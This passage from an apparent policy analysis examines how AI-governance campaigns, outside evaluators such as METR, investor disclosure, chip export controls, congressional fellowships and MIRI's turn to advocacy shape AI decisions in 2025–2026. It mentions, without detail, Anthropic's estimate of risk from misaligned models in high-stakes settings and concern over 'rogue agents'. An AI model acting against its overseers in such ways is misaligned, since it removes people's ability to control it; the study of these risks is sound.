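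The settlement's first serious test was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack happened while OpenAI was testing experimental models, so a power to stop releases could not have prevented it on its own. Paul Christiano joined the safety committee in September, which should make it better at judging technical risks. The settlement also left the attorneys general free to use their other powers, and California sued over the cybersecurity incidents 13 months after Bonta signed the memorandum.

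### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside evaluator can put pressure on a company by checking its safety claims and publishing the result. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated AI R&D and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned to revise the text, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for the expected changes. This is good evidence of influence because anyone can compare the two reviews. The review changed Anthropic's argument, but there is no sign that it affected any of the company's models.

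The second risk report, in August, led to a more important disagreement. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR saw, was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

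The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Cotra explains that Anthropic crosses it if the company sees, or expects to see, capabilities improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic's public position changed within days of METR publishing its view that the July models had plausibly crossed this threshold.

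| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 12 | METR begins examining internal data |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes its risk report |
| October 29 | METR's access ends |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes its review |
| November 9 | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
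| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR's review may well have contributed to Anthropic's admission, though it may not have forced it. The review could have had an influence even before November 5, since Anthropic had the right to redact it and must have seen it before publication.

But Anthropic had other reasons to change its wording. In August, it had already described the higher figure as plausible in its private report, and three more months of research would have produced new evidence. Its lawyers were also preparing documents for a stock listing. Anthropic didn't adopt METR's finding about the July models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that this is compatible with the statement about Mythos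 5.2, which concerned only one model.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. That fits either explanation. The publicly known order of events doesn't show which one is right, but Anthropic's internal messages from October might.

METR also depends on the companies it examines. Anthropic invited it in. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies have given it free usage and access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier review of another part of the August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*), but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. In November, by contrast, it made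 the extensive redactions that METR disclosed. A company that can decide what METR publishes, or whether to invite it back, isn't under the same pressure as one facing an attorney general.

### Investors and disclosure

Anthropic made its November statements in a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares to the public. It had submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June and publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26.

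Investors can sue over a prospectus, unlike a blog post or a voluntary risk report. If it contains a materially false statement, or misleads by leaving something important out, buyers who lose money can claim damages from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A company that privately expects to cross a safety threshold therefore has a good reason to tell investors. Once its shares are trading, it also has to report every quarter.

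However, this duty protects investors, so a company has to disclose a danger to the public only if it also matters to someone buying shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the original filing mentioned existential risk only briefly. In his view, Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company.

Outside shareholders will have little direct control over Anthropic. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the board. A pension fund worried about safety could publish its concerns or sell its shares, but it couldn't outvote the founders on those matters.

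Investors may also push for speed. At the proposed $70 to $78 each, the 825 million shares on offer would sell for about $58 billion to $64 billion, and people who pay that much will expect growth. Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, according to Rijo. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic fails. A shareholder who believes that warning might oppose a long waiting period between models. SoftBank's condition on its OpenAI investment similarly rewarded OpenAI for giving investors more and the charity less.

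### What a large customer can demand

A customer can ask an AI company for commitments that the public can't. A bank choosing between two AI models could insist on seeing safety test results, being told about serious incidents within a day, and being able to cancel if the company drops its safety policy. The company might agree to all this in a private contract while refusing to publish any of it. Other customers would then benefit only if the company found it easier to give everyone the same terms.

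The Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, pushed the company for fewer restrictions on its Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger national security.

The contract was small for Anthropic. In 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay it up to $200 million, a little over one day's revenue at the company's late-2026 rate. The designation is a much bigger threat, because defence contractors may also have to stop using Anthropic's products in their military work.

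Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25, an appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Other companies that keep some control over how customers use their models, even for safety reasons, could face the same argument. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

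Anthropic had kept both limits despite the pressure when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June. Military customers seem to have had more effect on the industry as a whole. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military work and began looking for defence partnerships. The index's reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work despite its limits, so the company was under pressure from both sides.

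### Paperwork or safety

Critics object that companies respond to all this pressure by producing documents, and then build AI much as they would have anyway.

The best evidence for this is what happened to the promises to pause. Anthropic had pledged to stop training if a model reached a certain threshold and the company couldn't be sure it would be safe. It dropped this pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the new policy as a way to build on what had worked and be more open about its decisions. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

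OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped similar pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute, though they and Anthropic published longer safety frameworks in the same period. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. In its index, the institute recommended that Anthropic restore its pause commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, the day after Axios covered the index, and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

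This is strong evidence that reputational pressure isn't enough to make a company keep a burdensome promise once its rivals stop making the same one. It is weaker evidence against the value of company documents in general, since some contain things a company would rather not admit. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous requests. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

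In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he was wrong to expect little from risk reports. He thinks Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, though he can't rule out that the company left out the worst. A regulator or a rival's safety team can learn from a disclosed failure even if the company that disclosed it changes nothing else.

The OpenAI settlement is harder to dismiss as a formality, because it gave a committee the power to stop a release and gave directors a legal duty. A case in which the committee delayed a profitable model against the executives' wishes would be a better test of that power. The attorneys general could ask whether this has happened at their regular meetings with the foundation, and press OpenAI to publish the answer.

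The documents' usefulness also depends on how long outsiders have to use them. Anthropic has published two risk reports, six months apart, and METR's criticism of the first led to changes in the text. If AI R&D is fully automated in 2035, evaluators could repeat this more than a dozen times, and Anthropic could address criticisms of each report in the next. If it happens in 2027, evaluators may get only one or two more chances, and campaigners would do better to push for giving someone outside the company the power to stop a training run.

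## How long-term research and field-building reach decisions

Briefings, draft bills, election spending and staff letters are aimed at decisions that people can already identify. A researcher who studies how inspectors might one day check compliance with an AI treaty has nobody to lobby, because no government has proposed such a treaty. In a 2020 essay for Oxford's now-closed Future of Humanity Institute, Allan Dafoe, who helped found the field of AI governance, explained how such work can still matter.

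In Dafoe's account, research creates assets that people use later, when they make important decisions. An asset can be a technical solution, a strategic insight, a competent adviser, a reputation for expertise, a connection to someone in power, or a shared view of the danger. The people who use these assets could be chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state.

Dafoe contrasts two ways of valuing research. In the product model, the value lies in answering a particular question. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model well, because everyone knew beforehand what they wanted from it. In the field-building model, most of the value comes from what the research does for the researchers and their field. Suppose a funder pays for a two-year study of treaty inspection that no government ever reads. The money was wasted under the product model, but under the field-building model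 it still helped to produce someone who understands inspection, knows the officials they interviewed, and has a publication that might persuade a minister to listen to them.

### The 80% estimate

Dafoe estimated that the research product accounts for about a fifth of the value of AI governance research, and the other assets for the rest. For AI safety research, he thought the product's share was larger but still less than half.

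These figures are Dafoe's judgements, and he gave no calculation for them. He was also building the field at the time, which gave him a reason to think highly of field-building. The exact figure matters a lot to a funder. A study whose findings are worth $100,000 is worth $500,000 in total if the findings make up 20% of its value, but $200,000 if they make up half.

The quality of the paper still matters. Dafoe thought most people should concentrate on producing good research, and compared this to government funding of basic science. Officials award grants mainly on the merits of the proposed research, even though they justify the spending largely by its by-products, such as trained scientists and new companies. A careless study would presumably teach its author less and do little for their reputation.

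Dafoe also thought the product model becomes more appropriate when a problem is clearer, more urgent and in need of a written solution. Parts of AI governance have reached that point since 2020. For example, a legislator working on a waiting period for new models needs a definition of "frontier AI R&D" that will hold up in court.

### Nuclear control in 1945 and 1946

Dafoe predicted that any blueprint for international control of AI written many years in advance was almost guaranteed to fail. He still thought people should try to write one, because they would learn things they could use when the real situation arose. His example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control after the Second World War.

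The novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and sketched how they might affect world politics. This helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate the danger of an arms race and the need for global control. But Wells couldn't have foreseen the conditions negotiators would face in 1945 and 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union were in conflict over Eastern Europe, Soviet spies had infiltrated the bomb project, and the United Nations had only just been founded.

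Individuals mattered too. The most serious plan for control, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, depended on the technical ability of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost prevented it. He had also encouraged American leaders to believe, wrongly, that only the United States would have the bomb for a long time. In Dafoe's view, Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted the plan and argued for it poorly. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

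Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts on many subjects who can adapt their knowledge to the situation and have the trust of powerful people. The example partly supports this. Scientists who already understood the technology helped produce a serious proposal within about three months. Untrained people could not have done this, however much money they had. But the proposal failed, so having experts available wasn't enough.

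The Wells example is also weak evidence against detailed plans, because Wells wrote a novel and nobody had such a plan from 1913 to try out. Plans written only a few years ahead can be useful, as California's vetoed audit requirement was to Illinois.

### From chip research to a rule

The US export controls on AI chips are a more recent case, and the people involved have described it in detail. The controls were based on the idea that computing power largely determines how capable an AI model can become. In 2018, OpenAI published an analysis showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every three to four months. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others, then at OpenAI, showed that models improved predictably as developers used more computing power. A government could therefore slow another country's AI development by restricting its supply of advanced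 chips.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, began work in 2019. One of its researchers was Saif Khan, a former technology lawyer with two physics degrees. CSET's list of his publications includes a guide to the chip supply chain and a proposal for the United States and its allies to jointly control exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. His colleague Ben Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020 that Americans should worry less about who had the most data and more about who had the most computing power.

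By 2021, Khan, Buchanan, CSET's director Jason Matheny and several others had joined the Biden administration, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Chris McGuire also joined from a commission, set up by Congress, that had separately recommended export controls. Tarun Chhabra, also from the CSET group, became a key architect of the policy and got the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to cooperate.

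The Commerce Department issued the rule on October 7, 2022. It stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China (CSIS, *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*) and restricted exports of chipmaking equipment. It also limited what US citizens and green card holders could do for Chinese chipmakers. Companies had to suspend some of their activities in China immediately, according to Ambrose (2022), *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*.

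### How much was due to the researchers?

It is well documented that the researchers proposed controls, took government jobs and then worked on the rule, but the effect of this on the rule is harder to establish.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CSET researchers proposed chip controls before 2021 | Their own publications | Documented |
| Several of them then worked on the rule | Interviews with officials, and Buchanan's account | Documented |
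| CSET and the commission were the most influential outside bodies | The judgement of Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS | Informed opinion |
| Without the researchers, the rule would have come later or covered less | Nothing to compare it with | Inference |

Several other causes contributed. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei could still buy advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea (Carnegie Endowment, 2022), so officials extended the restrictions to foreign companies that used American technology to make chips. The Biden team therefore inherited a tested legal tool.

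National security adviser Jake Sullivan supported the plan, and President Biden had approved it by early 2022. Officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's new H100 chip. That August, China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island. One former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the controls. The proposal was already prepared when this policy window opened.

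Some new restrictions on China's chip industry would therefore probably have come anyway. The researchers' most distinctive contribution may have been to include AI chips in the rule, at a time when few officials thought about AI. In the ChinaTalk interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled arriving at the White House in 2021 with ideas about computing power that he believed but couldn't prove. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the rule came out, and the case became much easier to make. If officials would otherwise have waited until then, the researchers may have brought the AI chip controls forward by about a year.

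A gap in the first rule undid part of that gain. Nvidia designed two slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800, and sold them to China legally until the Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023. Buchanan says that in hindsight he would have used the 2023 technical threshold from the start and restricted advanced memory chips sooner. Even officials who had studied the subject for years had trouble deciding which chips to cover.

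Nobody can divide the credit between the research and the people precisely enough to check the 80% figure. Buchanan says that he and others had worked out the theory by 2019 and 2020, but that getting the government to act was slow. Someone in a meeting told him, "you've worked out the theory, but what we're doing here is practice." Any official could have read the reports, which were public, but they became a rule after their authors had spent almost two years inside the government arguing for it. That fits Dafoe's field-building model. But the authors gained much of their expertise, and probably their job offers, by writing the reports.

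The team also chose arguments that didn't require colleagues to share its view of the future. To justify the controls, officials cited uses the chips were already suited to, such as nuclear weapons research and codebreaking. Someone who expected AI progress to stall could therefore support the rule.

Less than four years passed between CSET's launch and the rule. But in 2019 nobody could have specified which chips an official should restrict or when, so the early studies were still long-term research.

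### The controls after 2022

The Biden administration kept tightening the controls. In December 2024 it restricted China's access to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work quickly, and in its last days it published a rule governing AI chip sales worldwide. The Trump administration withdrew the worldwide rule in May 2025, five days after David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, attacked it on X. In August the administration reversed its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in return for 15% of the revenue.

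By then Khan had left government for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. On December 7, 2025, the institute published a report, listed on IFP's *Saif Khan* page, on the effects of selling China the more powerful H200. The next day, President Trump said he would allow such sales to approved customers, with the government taking 25%. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications to export the H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to a summary by AgentScout (2026), a CSIS analysis that April documented how far the controls had grown beyond their original scope.

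The researchers' influence on these decisions shrank quickly after they left the White House. The Wire China also reported in September 2025 that the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls had lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff. The White House had closed the National Security Council's technology directorate, which had helped design the controls. A former official compared the situation to "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could meanwhile take his case directly to the president.

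Expertise lasts longer than access to decision-makers. Khan and his colleagues still know how the chip supply chain works, and a future administration could hire them again. For now, they are experienced outside advocates. A funder who wants to influence chip policy in 2035 should expect several changes of government before then, and would do well to support experts whom either party might hire.

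People still disagree about whether the controls were a good idea. Nvidia says they cost American companies business and enriched Huawei, while supporters think they protected the US lead in AI. If the critics are right, the researchers used their large influence badly.

### Fellowships in Congress and the agencies

The CSET group found its own way into government, but fellowships offer other technical people a more organised route. Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET and recruit its staff, kept meeting people who understood the technology but were risky hires because they had never worked in policy. He later started the Horizon Fellowship, which trains such people and pays them while they work in government or at a think tank (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023)).

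Governments have trouble attracting these people themselves. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2017 survey in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States took government jobs, while more than 65% went to the private sector. These figures may have changed since. As an example of what can go wrong when a regulator lacks expertise, the paper describes how engineers at the US aviation regulator didn't fully understand the software later implicated in two Boeing 737 crashes. The software was wrongly classed as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny.

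Horizon fellows first do about ten weeks of part-time training in how the government works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts, and both sides decide whether they are a good match. The host directs the fellow's work, and Horizon pays the fellow's salary.

The 2027 fellowship pays a base salary of $130,000, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Benefits, training money and moving costs can raise the total to $153,000 for the year, excluding Horizon's own spending on recruitment and training. The $8.1 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores would have paid about 50 fellows for a year.

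A second programme, TechCongress, has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2015.

| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Federal agencies, Congress and think tanks | Congress |
| Number of fellows | More than 100, including alumni | Nearly 140 |
| What they did next | Over 90% of alumni took full-time jobs in policy or government | 30 of the first 123 became full-time congressional staff |

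In the last row, the Horizon figure includes jobs at think tanks and agencies, while the TechCongress figure counts only those who stayed in Congress. Some of the other 93 went to jobs elsewhere in the public sector, so the row doesn't show that Horizon is better at keeping people in public service.

A high retention rate is also weak evidence of counterfactual impact. Zwetsloot selects people willing to live on a government salary, and some of them would have gone into policy anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, reports that every fellow its staff interviewed credited Horizon with influencing their decision to enter public service, but cautions that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Horizon could get better evidence by checking how many of the applicants it narrowly rejected are working in policy five years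 later.

Fellows do ordinary staff work such as writing memos, preparing hearings and researching bills. In 2026, one fellow has been working on export controls for the majority staff of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. A placement like this can influence a decision within months and train someone who may be a senior official in ten years.

### The charge of hidden influence

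In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, which had also been CSET's main backer, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Some worked in the offices of the three senators closest to the majority leader's work on AI. Another, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come directly from OpenAI. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) described this as "covertly wielding influence".

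The critics feared that Open Philanthropy's network was drawing attention to distant risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. They also saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was still a charity, and the funder's fellows were now advising the people who might regulate the company.

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the programme independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning. He said Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

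The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay people who work in the federal government. Open Philanthropy had also openly advertised the original version of the fellowship on its website, with the eligibility rules and application questions. But a member of the public reading a bill probably wouldn't have known that a donor had paid one of the people advising its sponsor. Offices could largely fix this by listing each fellow and who pays them.

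Evidence that the fellows changed policy is weaker. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* renewed the criticism in 2025 and noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. His office didn't answer when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The article doesn't show that the fellow did, and a Republican senator who distrusted China could easily have proposed it without the fellow's help.

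The same article reports that some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation and against predictions of an AI catastrophe. Horizon had also placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Both facts make it hard to see the fellows as carrying out one donor's programme.

A donor can still have influence without telling any fellow what to think. An office that can get a free specialist in AI but has to pay for one in privacy law will probably do more work on AI. Horizon's independence policy doesn't remove this effect, because the fellowship exists largely to create it. Congress could remove it by hiring more specialists with public money. Zwetsloot himself says fellowships aren't a long-term solution and that the government needs its own permanent expertise. Without fellows or permanent experts, offices would rely more on lobbyists. Lazzaro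 notes that five large technology companies spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

### How fast a field can grow

Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, people trying to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, has historically grown by 10-25% a year. AI governance may grow at a different rate, but at a steady 10-25% a year, a field of 1,000 people would grow to about 1,600 to 3,100 after five years and 2,600 to 9,300 after ten.

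Not all of them will be ready to help. Suppose the original 1,000 are fully trained and each newcomer needs three years of training (an invented figure). The number of trained people then equals the size of the field three years earlier.

| Years from now | People in the field | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,200–1,600 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,600–3,100 | 1,200–1,600 |
| 10 | 2,600–9,300 | 1,900–4,800 |

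Recruitment adds no fully trained people in the first two years, and it can reduce the amount of work done. Suppose a field of 1,000 people grows by 25% a year, and each newcomer takes up a tenth of an experienced person's time and does no useful work during training. After two years, the field will do the work of about 940 people. It will pass its original 1,000 in the fourth year and reach about 4,300 after ten. The field would have done better to recruit nobody if AI R&D is fully automated in 2028, but stopping recruitment now would be a serious mistake if that happens in 2036.

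Newcomers usually do some useful work while they learn, so this example is too pessimistic about the early years. But it may be too optimistic about later years. Forethought warns that a movement can die out, lose its money or drift from its original values, and suggests lowering the assumed growth rate to allow for this.

Training time also varies a lot. Forethought considers outreach to high-school and college students much less valuable if automation comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. An experienced engineer or lawyer can move into policy faster, as Khan did, but the move still takes time. Applications for the 2027 Horizon Fellowship closed on August 30, 2026, and most fellows will start work the following summer. They will still be looking for placements in May 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI R&D.

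Horizon also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which moves people who already have government or policy experience into executive branch offices as soon as possible. On a short timeline, placing trained people in the right jobs will probably achieve more than recruiting newcomers.

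## How urgent campaigns and long-term capacity affect each other

Urgent campaigns and long-term work compete for people and money. For example, an experienced adviser who spends 2027 briefing legislators can't spend that year training newcomers. But each kind of work also produces things the other can use.

| | Short-horizon influence | Long-horizon research and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | Days to about five years | Usually more than five years, though a newly trained person can sometimes help within months |
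| What it produces | Briefings, bill text, lawsuits, public attention | Findings, experts, reputations, professional networks |
| Who can do it | People who already have access, standing or relevant experience | Also students, academics and people changing careers |
| How people measure success | A decision, compared with what would have happened anyway | Publications and job placements, and decisions much later |
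| Typical failure | The bill dies, or passes without the parts that mattered | The work comes too late, or nobody uses it |
| What remains if advanced AI comes earlier than expected | Any rules already in force | Half-trained people and unfinished studies |
| What remains if it comes later | Contacts, tested text, and any damage to reputations | Most of the skills, but some findings will be out of date |

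### What a campaign can cost later work

Advocates who rely on a forecast can lose people's trust if it turns out wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, has warned about advanced AI for more than two decades. When MIRI published a communications strategy in 2024, a commenter objected that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write the crucial program by hand, mocked neural networks, and played down the importance of computing power. Companies now build AI by training neural networks with enormous amounts of computing power. Clara Collier, reviewing a later book by Yudkowsky for *Asterisk*, credited him with admitting his mistake about neural networks, but complained that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". A MIRI employee replied that the argument never depended on how people would build AI, because any sufficiently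 powerful system would be very hard to make safe. Even if that is right, MIRI has to explain it to people who remember the old predictions.

Changing a forecast seems to have done less harm in Congress. The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions, but a Senate subcommittee still heard testimony from its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, on September 30. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that companies had about a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2028. The hearing came three weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning, when senators were unusually willing to listen. They may be less patient if companies have not automated AI research by the end of 2028.

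A campaign can also tie an issue to one party. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, proposed a US ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). If Republicans come to see the whole subject as Sanders's cause, researchers will find it harder to advise a Republican government in 2033.

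So far, opinion hasn't split cleanly along party lines. MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026) reports that Stacy Garrity, a Republican nominee in Pennsylvania, supports a pause in the AI buildout, and that a progressive pollster asked what would happen if Vice President JD Vance claimed the moratorium first. Some advocates also look for allies on both sides. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares, has endorsements from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon (MIRI, 2025).

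Advocates who settle for a weak law may make a stronger one harder to pass. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* warned that a federal bill with a preemption clause would stop states from strengthening their frontier safety laws, leaving the job to Congress, which had passed nothing. The analyst Anton Leicht thought the trade worthwhile because the government would start building the capacity to oversee AI sooner. Without preemption, states can go beyond weak laws, as Illinois did with its annual audits. Long-term advocates should therefore worry more about preemption than about modest requirements.

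Campaigns also provoke opponents, who may still be active when slower work is ready. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million after its campaign against Alex Bores. Someone who proposes a treaty in 2032 may face a well-funded group that formed in 2025 to fight a state bill.

### What a campaign can leave behind

Campaigning groups also train people. MIRI's governance team runs an eight-week research fellowship that pays $1,200 a week, partly to find future staff, according to a listing by Granted AI. Campaigning groups also build relationships they can use again. When ControlAI wanted signatures for a ban on superintelligence, it could return to the politicians who had signed its first statement.

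Failed proposals can set precedents, as California's vetoed audit requirement did for Illinois. MIRI argued more broadly in its 2024 strategy update that even if policymakers weren't ready to halt large training runs, advocates could lay groundwork for them to use after a major AI disaster that humanity survived.

Researchers also learn what to study by meeting with officials. MIRI's governance team had mostly asked high-level questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power used for frontier AI. By late 2025, it wanted to know which laws could require such monitoring, what each option would cost, and what engineers would have to build to make the checks tamper-proof. The Future of Life Institute is paying for similar work at the Institute for Security and Technology, which plans to bring companies, evaluators and officials together on the technical problems of AI that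 improves itself.

Long-term work affects campaigns too, as when researchers who had studied the chip supply chain helped the Biden administration write its export controls. But a field can prepare for too long. When ChatGPT drew politicians' attention to AI in 2023, the field had worked more on describing the problem than on drafting proposals.

### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI had changed course several times before it took up campaigning. Its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme. Soares wrote in December 2020 that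 this programme had "largely failed".

In 2023, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities. It gave two main reasons in the strategy update:

- It no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected.
- The public and politicians took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article demanding a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom.

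Short timelines were only part of the reason MIRI shifted its focus from research to policy. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. Agent foundations research might have produced something useful by 2032, but MIRI's leaders doubted it. They had come to think the research would help less than they once expected, even on a medium timeline. MIRI called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew of was less likely to work.

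Its main goal became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. As a fallback, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or impose a moratorium later.

### What MIRI stopped and what it has produced

In June 2024, MIRI announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Its leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's charitable status, but decided against it. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, team member Abram Demski wrote that he lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to discussions about the team's future, and later to looking for grants and jobs.

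Former members helped set up the Agent Foundations Field Network. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $165,000 for the network's technical research. In the same year, the fund offered MIRI a matching grant of $1.6 million, almost ten times as much.

The change also slowed MIRI's own campaigning at first. Answering a forum post by Roko, an employee gave the work of switching as a large part of the reason why 2024 looked quieter than 2023. Since then, MIRI has produced:

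- *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list in 2025;
- a draft treaty, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, developed into a proposal to halt dangerous AI progress while keeping today's safe applications available;
- evidence to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and advice on verification to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers;
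- six governance papers for a 2026 workshop and a daily AI news channel, both described in MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

MIRI still does research, but most of it now supports policy. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for operations. Donors were slow to support this shift. MIRI says its fundraiser at the end of 2025 raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money, against a goal of $6 million. It has since received some large donations, including one of at least $500,000 from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor.

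Most items on this list are outputs. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that by September 2026, legislators in the United States and the UK wanted to ban superintelligence. In June, Anthropic had said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, which is close to MIRI's off switch. MIRI probably helped make these positions respectable, but ControlAI drafted the British bill, and the July attack on Hugging Face alarmed people who had never heard of MIRI.

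### What critics made of the change

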